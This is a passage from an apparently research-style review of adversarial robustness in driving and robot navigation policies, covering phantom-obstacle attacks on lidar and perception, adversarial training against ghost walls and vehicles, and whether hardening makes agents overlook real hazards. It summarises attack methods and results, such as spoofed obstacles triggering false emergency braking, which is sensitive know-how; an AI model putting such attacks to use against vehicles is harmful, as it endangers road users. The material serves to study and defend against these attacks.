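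The false-activation tests use harmless objects. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick, like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked test vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it increases the car's peak deceleration by 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) or more beyond what the driver's own braking would produce. This allows a brief, mild touch of the brakes but not an emergency stop.

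A car that never brakes would fail the first group of tests, and a car that brakes for everything would fail the second. Agent B, which stops for only 60% of real hazards, would be very unlikely to pass. But the standard would not show whether a car can recognise an injected obstacle, because the plate and the parked vehicles are real objects that the car can safely pass, and manufacturers know about both tests in advance. The results are also pass or fail, so they do not give a false-stop rate. Researchers could still run the must-brake tests before and after hardening, with an attack under way.

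The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, published its final rule on automatic emergency braking on May 9, 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule that November, clarifying the requirements for warning signals and correcting an error in a pedestrian test. Most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The proposal is not yet final, and the agency has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

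Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". Most new cars already have automatic braking, so the dispute is about how well it must perform. The insurer-funded IIHS reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

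### Has anyone measured both errors?

No published study appears to report both missed hazards and false stops for a single policy hardened against an attacker, though several report something close.

Two papers measure both false braking and delayed braking in vehicles without hardening. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), phantom obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and making real obstacles seem 20% farther away delayed braking by half a second on average. In the simulations in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, shifting a vehicle's reported position into the victim's lane caused false braking in 9 of 12 runs, and shifting it out of the lane delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10. These figures cannot be combined into a d′ for recognising fakes, because in the delayed-braking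 runs the attacker had altered the data about the real hazard. The two errors come from different attacks, and the figures don't measure how the vehicles treat an unaltered hazard while an attacker injects fakes.

Bouferroum and colleagues do measure discrimination, but in a filter that cleans lidar data before other software uses it. On recordings of real mirror attacks, the filter removed 96.31% of the points belonging to a phantom vehicle and left 99.99% of 22.9 million other points untouched. This is a strong result, but it counts points rather than obstacles. The remaining 0.01%, about 2,300 points, would hardly matter if they were scattered over roads and walls, but if many of them belonged to one pedestrian, the filter could hide a real hazard.

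The closest study of a driving policy has no attacker. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to imitate an expert driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each agent received a top-down map of its surroundings. The ordinary agent trained on accurate maps, and the other trained on maps with randomly added "ghost" objects. Every object in the second set of maps also had a confidence score showing how likely it was to exist, and ghosts usually had lower scores than real objects.

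| Agent | Ghosts in test | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ghost-trained | Yes | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

The ghost-trained agent no longer slows down for ghosts but sometimes crashes, which is weak evidence that it resembles B. Bühler and colleagues note that the collision figures have little statistical significance. The percentages in the paper would fit about 40 runs per setting, in which case 5% is two collisions. Those crashes may also not have been caused by ignoring a real obstacle. Average speed is an equally indirect measure of false stops.

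There is also some evidence that the ghost-trained agent can tell ghosts from real objects. In one illustration, it ignores a ghost and, moments later, stops for a real object. But the confidence scores already contained much of the information it needed. When the researchers deleted low-confidence objects from the ordinary agent's map, its speed recovered to 4.0 m/s, also with a 5% collision rate. The experiment did not test fake objects with high confidence scores, which an attacker who can create a convincing vehicle may be able to produce.

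Jin, Han and Wang (2022), in *Conquering Ghosts*, also used CARLA but gave their network no confidence scores. It had to judge each vehicle by whether its movements fitted the surrounding traffic. Real vehicles react to one another, while the ghosts, which the researchers placed at random, did not. The researchers first trained part of the network to label vehicles as real or ghost, then trained the whole network to copy an expert's steering, acceleration and braking. They scored how closely it did so on a scale from 0 to 1, always with real vehicles present. With three real vehicles, the results were:

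| Network | No ghosts | One ghost | Two ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained without ghosts | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Same design, trained with 0 to 2 ghosts | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simpler design, trained with 0 to 2 ghosts | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Training with ghosts greatly improved performance when ghosts were present but worsened it when they were absent. The ghost-trained network even did better with one ghost than with none. Training may have made it act as if ghosts were always present, and so respond less to real vehicles when there were none, but the scores are not enough to confirm this. Average braking is some evidence against it. Without ghosts, the network braked almost as much as the one trained without them (0.125 against 0.128). With one ghost, its braking stayed about the same, while the simpler network's rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

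A network might brake too little for a real car and too much somewhere else, and an average might not show the missed hazard. Jin and colleagues added the ghosts themselves and recorded when the expert braked, so they could check for this by counting separately how often the network failed to brake when the expert did and how often it braked for a ghost alone.

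## What does adversarial training teach an agent about obstacles that are not there?

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) hardened teams of simulated robots against an attacker who adds faint "ghost walls" to their view of a grid. The grid is simple enough to work out how a perfect agent would tell ghost walls from real ones and compare the trained agents with it. The trained agents learned part of this distinction, but what they learned works only on faint ghost walls.

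### Ghost walls on a grid

The robots move in POGEMA, a simulator in which several agents navigate a grid at the same time. Ahmed used 8 by 8 maps with four agents and walls in about a tenth of the cells. On each of up to 64 steps, an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits. It observes only the 5 by 5 block of cells around it, as three layers (channels) of 0s and 1s, or 75 numbers in total. One layer marks walls, another marks other agents, and the third has a single mark showing the direction of the goal. All four agents use the same neural network, which has no memory of earlier observations.

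At every step, the attacker can shift each number by up to ε, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.15, an empty cell can read 0.15 in the wall layer, which is a ghost wall, and a real wall can fade to 0.85. Each attack can therefore combine injection of false walls with partial removal of real ones.

The attacks are designed to change the action the network would otherwise choose. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates whether raising or lowering each input number would weaken the preferred action, then shifts every number in that direction by the full ε in a single step. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and takes ten smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time.

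In the simulator, described in *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), an agent that tries to enter a wall stays where it is. Ahmed's main score is the success rate, the share of agents that reach their goals in time.

### What the training loss rewards

Ahmed began with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, but limits how far the policy can move in one update. The hardened version, Adv-PPO, minimises this loss:

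L = L_PPO + c_V L_V − c_H H + β R_smooth + κ R_SA

- L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss. In about 30% of the training examples, Ahmed replaces the true observation with an attacked one.
- L_V trains a second output of the network to predict future reward, which PPO needs in order to judge whether an action did better than expected.
- H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Subtracting it from the loss encourages exploration.
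- R_smooth measures how much the action probabilities change when random noise shifts each number by up to 0.08.
- R_SA measures the same change for the worst shift of up to 0.15 that a five-step attack can find.

The constants c_V, c_H, β and κ set the weight of each term. Ahmed keeps κ at zero for the first 5% of training and then raises it gradually, so that the agents learn the task first. The attacked examples target a frozen copy of the original policy. In early experiments they targeted the current policy, which became almost deterministic and stopped exploring within a few iterations. Ahmed picks the final policy by its success under attack instead of its reward without one.

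R_SA is the penalty from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, adapted to a team:

R_SA = E [ max over δ of KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + δ) ) ]

Here o is the true observation and δ is the attacker's change to it. The penalty measures how far the policy's behavior under attack differs from what it currently does on the true observation. If the policy walks into a real wall when there is no attack, the penalty is lowest when it also walks into the wall under attack.

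When the attacker's budget is small, the agent must still tell real walls from ghosts to keep its actions unchanged, going round walls that have faded to 0.85 and ignoring ghosts at 0.15. With a budget of 1, the attacker could turn any observation into any other, so the penalty could reach zero only if the agent behaved the same way whatever it observed, like the random policy that no attacker could harm.

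Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, state the assumption behind this kind of training, which is that an attacker can present only observations that call for the same best action as the true one. They prove that the best policy without an attack is then also the best policy under attack, so robustness need not reduce performance. They argue that small changes to an observation rarely alter the best action. But a false wall shown at full strength in the middle of the best route does alter it, so their result does not cover that case.

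Ahmed's second method fine-tunes the Adv-PPO policy with a term from MACER (maximum certified radius), a technique developed for classifiers. It builds on randomised smoothing. Suppose one adds random noise with standard deviation σ to an observation many times, and the policy chooses its favourite action in a share p_A of the noisy copies. The certified radius is

R(o) = σ z(p_A)

where z is the function used to calculate d′. No change to the observation smaller than R(o) can alter the action that wins the vote among noisy copies. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

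The MACER term penalises the policy when this radius is below 0.20. Since σ is 0.10, the favourite action must win about 98% of the noisy copies to avoid the penalty. This again rewards consistency, whether or not the favourite action is good. Ahmed gave the term a small weight of 0.05 because weights of 0.30 or more made the policy almost deterministic.

### How well the hardened agents did

Ahmed tested each policy in 21 attack settings. Ten used FGSM or PGD, at five budgets each, and the other eleven used three kinds of random sensor fault at different strengths. Each setting had 30 episodes, or 120 individual agents.

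| Policy | Success without attack | Mean over 21 attack settings | Worst setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER applied afterwards | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adv-PPO, MACER applied afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

Hardening greatly improved success under attack and barely reduced it without one. The figures for Adv-PPO with MACER are averages over three fine-tuning runs, which scored 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% in their worst settings. All three started from the same training run, so they do not show how much the result would vary if Ahmed repeated the whole procedure. Adv-PPO with MACER had a mean score 2.4 percentage points higher than Adv-PPO alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.9.

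The last row of the table describes a failed variant. Ahmed used a finished Adv-PPO policy as a teacher and trained a student network to have a large certified radius in situations recorded from the teacher. The student had the largest radius of all, but only 57.5% of its agents reached their goals when not under attack. Ahmed attributes this to the student making different choices from the teacher, which led it into situations missing from the recordings, where it had learned nothing useful. The successful version avoids this by applying the MACER term to situations the policy itself reaches during training.

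The student's failure also shows that consistency is weak evidence of competence. The student was the hardest policy to sway by this measure, but it performed worst both without an attack and in the worst attack setting.

### Why did one step do more harm than ten?

One pair of results is suspicious. Ahmed attributes the unhardened policy's 2.5% to FGSM with a budget of 0.20. A separate check used ten-step PGD with five random starts and kept the lowest of the five success rates:

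| Policy | PGD, budget 0.20 | PGD, budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

With the same budget of 0.20, 2.5% of the unhardened agents succeeded under the single-step attack and 72.5% under the ten-step attack. Normally the attack with more steps is stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an ordinary image classifier was right 27.5% of the time under single-step FGSM but only 1.2% under seven-step PGD. Two guides to testing defences list a stronger single-step attack as a warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says it often means that the attack with more steps contains a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests that the multi-step attack's search has probably become stuck.

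Another possible explanation, which Ahmed does not discuss, is that FGSM can trap the agent in a loop. Both attacks try to change the agent's next action, but success depends on the whole route. FGSM involves no randomness, so an agent that returns to the same cell with its surroundings unchanged gets the same false observation and makes the same wrong move. It can move back and forth between two cells until time runs out. PGD's random start may produce a different move and free the agent.

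Such loops occur in POGEMA even without an attacker. An earlier paper on the simulator, *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022), tested a conventional route planner on 32 by 32 maps with 16 agents. The planner solved 38% of them, and 98% when agents that were going back and forth were made to wait half the time. On 8 by 8 maps with four agents, the same change raised the figure from 82% to 90%.

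Ahmed could separate these explanations by counting how often each attack changes an agent's action. If PGD changes more actions than FGSM but does less damage, loops are the likely cause. If it changes fewer, something is probably wrong with the PGD attack. Until then, the worst-case figures are best read as the worst results among the attacks tried. Ahmed claims no more than this and notes that better attacks might lower the scores.

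### A rule that would defeat every small attack

Ahmed's set-up has a simple solution, although the paper does not mention it. The following argument is an inference from the set-up and not one of Ahmed's findings. A real wall starts at 1, so under attack it reads at least 1 − ε. A ghost wall starts at 0 and reads at most ε. Whenever ε is below 0.5,

ghost wall ≤ ε < 0.5 < 1 − ε ≤ real wall

Rounding every number to the nearest whole number would therefore recover the true observation exactly, including the layers that mark other agents and the goal. The largest budget that Ahmed names is 0.30, at which real walls have values of at least 0.70 and ghost walls at most 0.30. The paper does not list the five budgets behind the main results. At any budget below 0.5, the original PPO policy could take rounded inputs and, without adversarial training, would succeed about 96% of the time under FGSM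 and PGD, the same rate as with no attack.

Ahmed deliberately left out any such filter, to put the whole defence into training. The rounding rule still gives a standard for judging the training, and the hardened agents fall short of it. At a budget of 0.30, Adv-PPO with MACER succeeded 75.8% of the time instead of about 95%. This is partly because the training attacks went only up to 0.15 and the agents rarely saw a ghost wall as strong as 0.30. At 0.20 the success rate was also lower than the standard, at 82.5%, though that gap is about 15 agents in 120 and chance may account for some of it.

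Neural networks can learn such a rule from adversarial training alone. The image classifier in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, whose images are almost entirely black and white. After training, its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each took a single pixel as input and passed on its brightness only above some cut-off, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. When the researchers tried to build these features in by hand instead, PGD attacks fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

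Others had more success with an explicit rule. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), researchers rounded each pixel of the digits to black or white before feeding the image to an ordinary network. A many-step attack with a budget of 0.3 then caused errors on at most 11.4% of images, about the same rate as with adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that networks with a built-in cut-off needed far fewer training examples to become robust on the same digits. Ahmed's agents may therefore have partly learned the rounding rule and have needed more training, or stronger attacks during training, to learn it fully.

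Cut-offs can also make a network look more robust than it is. If a small change in an input value has no effect on the output, an attack such as FGSM or PGD has no gradient to follow, even if a larger change would succeed. Researchers have suspected this in digit classifiers, but *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of filters that apply cut-offs and the problem. Attacks that do not use gradients are a useful check.

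### Ghost walls at full strength

The rounding rule is useless against an attacker who can write a 1 into an empty cell. The agent then observes exactly what it would on another map with a real wall there, so even an agent that had learned the rule perfectly would treat the false wall as real. Ahmed draws the maps at random, which makes a wall plausible in almost any cell, and the network has no memory of whether the cell was empty a moment earlier.

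The training can therefore teach an agent mostly that ghost walls are faint, which is a result of the attack budget. Most ghost vehicles in the CARLA experiment had low confidence scores, which offered a similar shortcut.

The digit classifiers had the same weakness. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated each image by 20 degrees before attacking it. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the network with rounding and the adversarially trained one, although both made few errors on rotated digits that had not been attacked. When five random pixels in each image were also flipped, accuracy fell below 50%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that a cut-off can also cause the opposite error, in which a network gives the same answer for two images that people would label differently.

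Ahmed argues that small budgets are realistic because sensor errors, detection noise and reflections all fall within them. This is doubtful for a grid whose cells are either free or blocked, because a reflection that a sensor reported as a wall would change the cell all the way from 0 to 1. Small budgets suit a system whose cells contain probabilities better, and then only for phantoms that the sensor barely registers. The spoofed vehicles that made Apollo brake were not that faint, since its perception software output them as vehicles.

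Two of the random faults in Ahmed's tests go beyond the budget. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen numbers to 0 or 1, so it can create ghost walls at full strength and erase real ones. Channel dropout blanks whole layers, which can make every wall in view vanish. The agents weren't trained on either fault, so these tests could show whether they learned more than to discount faint walls.

Ahmed publishes no separate results for these faults, which make up seven of the 21 settings in the mean, and the published curves cover only FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise. But Adv-PPO with MACER must have averaged at least 84% across those seven settings, because otherwise even perfect scores in the other 14 would leave its overall mean below 94.8%. That is a good result in absolute terms, but the same calculation puts the unhardened policy's average anywhere from 20% to 100%, so hardening may have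 helped a great deal against these faults or not at all.

Even a high score would be only modest evidence that an agent can handle injected obstacles. The paper does not state how many cells the noise alters, and at a low rate most ghost walls would appear away from the agent's route, whereas an attacker would place them across it and keep them there. The certified radius is too small to cover one ghost wall at full strength, which is a change of size 1, nearly five times the largest average radius in Ahmed's results. With the noise level and number of samples used, the procedure could not have certified a radius above about 0.22 for any policy.

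### What it costs to hit a real wall

All of Ahmed's attack settings included real walls, so the agents could not succeed simply by ignoring the wall layer and heading straight for their goals. An agent that kept pushing against a wall would run out of time. The success rate is therefore more informative than in a test where every obstacle is fake.

The success rate still misses many errors. In POGEMA, walking into a wall costs one step but does no damage, and the simulator's default reward has no penalty for it. Ahmed added a small penalty during training, but the success rate doesn't include it. The longest direct route on an 8 by 8 map is 14 moves, which leaves 50 steps to spare. An agent could therefore hit real walls dozens of times and still count as a complete success, whereas a warehouse robot that hit a wall once might injure someone. Ahmed's maps also contain few walls. Skrynnik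 and colleagues fill 30% of the cells in their standard maps, three times as many as Ahmed, and call maps with fewer obstacles trivial.

An agent with a memory can even do better by trying to walk through a wall that may be fake than by going round it. Going round typically takes two extra moves, while trying to walk through wastes one step if the wall is real. A missed hazard is then half as bad as a false stop, so under the cost-weighted stopping rule the agent should go round only if the wall is more than two-thirds likely to be real. For a car whose missed hazards are 1,000 times as bad as its false stops, the threshold is about 0.1%.

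Ahmed's network has no memory, so it would probably keep trying to enter the same wall until its view changed. Missed hazards can therefore lower the success rate, but only when an agent stays stuck long enough to miss its goal. POGEMA checks every move for collisions, so a tester could count how often agents try to enter real walls with and without an attack. Ahmed does not report this count.

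## Does hardening make agents overlook real hazards?

Hardening can make a neural network ignore changes that matter. Researchers have measured this directly in image classifiers, but the evidence from robots and vehicles is harder to interpret. Several hardened policies crash more often than ordinary ones, but most of the experiments do not show whether these policies ignore obstacles or have become worse at the task in general.

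### How robustness can go too far

Training a policy to act the same way under attack is safe only if no change within the attack budget alters what the agent should do. If the budget is large enough to add a whole car to an empty lane, that condition fails, and the agent may drive into a real car.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this problem for classifiers. They assume an oracle O, in practice a group of people, that gives the correct label for any input. Let f be the network, x an input that it labels correctly, and x* an altered input at a distance of at most ε from x. The network can fail in two ways:

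- In a sensitivity failure, f(x*) ≠ f(x) although the correct label is still the same. This is the usual adversarial example.
- In an invariance failure, f(x*) = f(x) although the correct label has changed, so O(x*) ≠ O(x).

Braking because of a few altered pixels is a sensitivity failure. Driving on when a real car appears is an invariance failure.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of x. If some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), a network that is robust only up to ε*(x) may still react to it, but one that is robust beyond ε*(x) gives the wrong answer when the correct label changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

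In Ahmed's grid of ghost walls, each agent receives 75 numbers. Shifting all of them by 0.15 produces a harmless haze, while a new wall changes one number by 1. If size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the haze has a size of 0.15 × √75, or about 1.3, and the wall has a size of 1, so an agent that ignored every change up to 1.3 would also ignore the wall. If size means the largest change to any one number, as in Ahmed's attack budget, the haze has a size of 0.15 and the wall 1, so an agent can ignore the haze and still respond to the wall.

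### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their program took an image, found the most similar image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%.

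The team then checked how often several networks agreed with the people. The last three columns include only images that people now read as a different digit:

| Network | Unaltered digits | A few pixels changed | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Hardened, budget of 0.3 per pixel | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
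| Hardened, budget of 2 for the image as a whole | 99% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The ordinary network also made many mistakes, but both hardened networks did worse on every kind of altered image. Some of these images were outside the budgets used in training, so hardening had not trained the networks to ignore those changes. In further tests, a network hardened with a budget of 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more, even though it did not resist attacks that large.

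Another network was mathematically proven to keep the original label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. When images were altered by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and the original label was no longer correct for these altered images.

Both hardened networks in the table still scored 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrow dataset, in which all the digits are centred and upright. In such data, crude features can predict the label well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and is hard for an attacker to change, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. A driving dataset could have the same weakness. If every stopped car in it were part of a queue, a policy that brakes only for queues would pass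 any test drawn from the same data but would hit a single broken-down car.

Rotating and shifting the training digits made the hardened networks agree with people more often, but those hardened against large changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

These budgets are unusually large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand such big changes. Newer work on photographs is more favourable to small budgets. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) examines which changes to an image leave a chosen unit in a network responding as before. It reports that, for networks hardened with a budget of 4/255, the resulting images were on average easier to interpret than those for an ordinary network. The changes these hardened networks ignore may therefore be closer to the ones they should ignore.

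However, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still finds the trade-off in a network's last layer, which turns image features into a label. The standard layer reacts strongly to small differences between features, which helps it separate similar classes but makes it easier to fool. A layer that measures the distance to a typical example of each class is more robust but less accurate. Wang combines the two and reports that this makes already adversarially trained networks more robust, so a better design can ease the trade-off.

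### A robot that takes more risks

The most direct evidence about real obstacles comes from Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a maze 10 metres square, using 20 lidar readings and its distance and direction from the goal. In some mazes, strong random noise distorted the lidar inside a rectangular zone. The researchers trained one PPO policy without noise and another with a zone 3 metres square, then recorded 100 runs in each test:

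| Training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Noise | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| No noise | Zone 7 metres square | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Noise | Zone 7 metres square | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Inside the noisy zone, the ordinary policy often stood still, while the hardened one kept going. The hardened policy reached the goal almost twice as often but also crashed more than twice as often, so counting only successes would have shown a clear improvement and missed the added crashes.

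Because lidar in heavy noise no longer shows where obstacles are, mazes without noise are a better test of whether a policy ignores them. In those mazes, the hardened policy crashed about 50% more often than the ordinary one. The difference was ten crashes in 100 runs, which could be chance, but over 500 runs the hardened policy succeeded 68% of the time and the ordinary one 83%. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that the hardened policy had learned to give up some collision avoidance to reach more goals.

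The reward encouraged this because the robot lost 1 point for crashing and the same amount for standing still for a whole episode. A robot that could not see well therefore had little reason to wait. A larger penalty for crashing might have made the policy more cautious, but the researchers did not test one.

How much hardening reduced success also depended on the learning algorithm. Noise training cut the success rate of TD3, another standard algorithm, from 87.2% to 69.6% in clear mazes and did not help it in noisy ones. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and has a memory, lost much less. It navigated by camera and was hardened with zones where the image went black. Its success rate fell from 90.8% to 86.4% in clear mazes and rose from 73.2% to 80.6% in mazes with a blackout zone the same size as in training.

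### Hardening a robot to stop

Hardening can also make a robot respond more to obstacles. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One of its networks turns 541 lidar readings into one of seven movement commands. The researchers defined sets of scans, called safety domains, in which something is very close in front of the robot, and trained the network never to choose a forward command for any of them. The loss was

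(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ (1/k) Σⱼ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x))

The first part is the ordinary loss over n recorded scans xᵢ with correct commands yᵢ. The second part is the loss on the worst scan in each of k safety domains Dⱼ, where zⱼ stands for the commands that do not move the robot forward. The constant λ balances them. Ordinary adversarial training is a special case in which each domain is a small region around a training example.

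At the first safety level, the domains cover scans with three neighbouring readings below 20 centimetres. At the second, one such reading is enough. The third also covers scans in which the other readings are longer. On the physical robot, the ordinary network completed all seven test scenarios, while the networks at the three safety levels completed five, four and none. At the first two levels, the networks failed only while the robot was moving forward.

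An attack could fool the ordinary network into driving forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, but the safety-trained networks were provably immune to this. In this experiment, hardening prevented one kind of missed hazard but made the robot worse at its job. The training explicitly required the networks to respond to nearby objects, which a penalty for changing behaviour under attack does not do.

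The robot's camera network, which recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on or off, had ordinary adversarial training. With pixel budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness steps out of 255, it switched the robot on or off without a command 2, 2 and 18 times, respectively. The researchers did not count missed commands, so these figures show a loss of accuracy but not whether a hardened robot would ignore a signal to stop.

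The lead author and two colleagues returned to the question with newer methods and 456 trained models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022). They found that larger networks and better training reduced the accuracy lost to hardening, especially together. On new gesture images, the best ordinarily trained network scored 94.1%. The largest hardened network scored 88.9% on those images and 89.7% under attack on a separate set. With ordinary training, the same network scored 85.9% and 20.8% on the same two tests, so hardening did not lower its accuracy.

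The results were worse on the other two tasks. No safety-trained lidar network reached the 80% accuracy that the earlier robot had needed. In simulated driving, most ordinary models stayed on the road in all 200 runs under summer and winter conditions like those in training. Models hardened with large budgets could not drive safely even in those conditions, and hardening was especially harmful in autumn scenes, which were absent from training. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. The driving test counted only departures from the road, so it did not measure how the models respond to obstacles.

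### Bright screens and false floors

Hardened policies can also become too sensitive to changes they should ignore. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested ordinary and hardened Atari-playing policies on brighter, blurred, rotated and shifted images. One of the two hardening methods came from Zhang and colleagues (2020). When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness value, the hardened policy's score collapsed, while the ordinary policy played almost as well as before.

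Ordinary training did not consistently do better. In a second comparison, which used one fixed strength for each change, nearly every policy collapsed. The clearest exception was a hardened policy in the game BankHeist, which lost 0.3% of its score to blurring while the ordinary policy lost 98%. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training mostly protects against changes in fine detail and can leave a policy more vulnerable to broad changes, such as in brightness. A car with this weakness might miss a pedestrian in bright sunlight, but it would do so because it was too sensitive to light, not because it had learned to ignore obstacles.

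Some attacks create false obstacles and hide real ones in the same image. An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models*, trained a network to mark where a robot can drive in a camera image. Their attack made the network mistake some floor for obstacles and some walls and furniture for floor. They scored the network by dividing the overlap between the marked and correct areas by the total area the two cover, where 1 is perfect. The attack lowered the score from 0.881 to 0.787, and adversarial training recovered about half of the loss, raising it to 0.835. Adding a penalty for differences between the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images raised it to 0.865.

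In the example images, adversarial training alone restored part of the floor that the attack had turned into obstacles. The added penalty was better at correcting areas wrongly marked as floor, which are the more dangerous error because a robot may drive into an obstacle there. These few images are only weak evidence that training repairs one error more easily than the other, and the overall score doesn't separate the two. Making the penalty ten times stronger sharply reduced performance, which An and colleagues attribute to the network smoothing away too much. Their best network also mistook chairs with thin legs for floor, but the unhardened network had trouble with the same scene.

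### Why clean success says little about rare hazards

Hardening does not always make agents perform worse when there is no attack. Ahmed's hardened agents did as well as the ordinary ones on clean maps. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents hardened against changes in physics matched or beat the alternatives on five simulated control tasks in normal conditions. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of robustness tests, reports that training with disturbances may improve results in undisturbed tests, although the disturbances in the comparison behind that remark affected the reward and not the agent's observations.

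Success rates are much less informative about hazards that the usual task seldom includes. Suppose a real obstacle blocks the way on one trip in 1,000, and every other trip succeeds. An agent that stops for 99% of real hazards succeeds on 99.999% of its trips. Agent B in the earlier three-agent example, which stops for only 60%, succeeds on 99.96%. It misses 40 times as many hazards, but its success rate is only 0.039 percentage points lower. A test of 120 trips has an 89% chance of including no such obstacle. A tester would need about 100,000 ordinary trips to encounter 100 of them, or could place an obstacle in the agent's path 100 times.

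More trips do not help if all the obstacles are of a familiar kind. In *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection*, Zhuang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a drone policy trained with only other drones as obstacles. With one to four drone-shaped obstacles, between 88.3% and 90.6% of the drones reached their goals. With cubes instead, success fell from 83.2% with one cube to 67.8% with four. The policy had no adversarial training, so hardening did not cause the drop, but a hardened policy could have the same weakness.

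### Training a policy to ignore some changes and react to others

Zhuang and colleagues reduced the problem with a method that resembles hardening. They added noise and blur to the drones' depth images and trained the policy to keep its internal features, its actions and its estimates of future reward the same despite these changes. They also trained a filter to switch off features that varied too much. In an unfamiliar forest with obstacles, the share of drones reaching their goals rose from 87.7% to 98.6%. When they dropped any of the three consistency requirements, the share was no higher than 87.7%, and with only one requirement it fell as low as 2.1%. Training for consistency can therefore help a policy avoid real obstacles or ruin its ability to do so, depending on which requirements are used.

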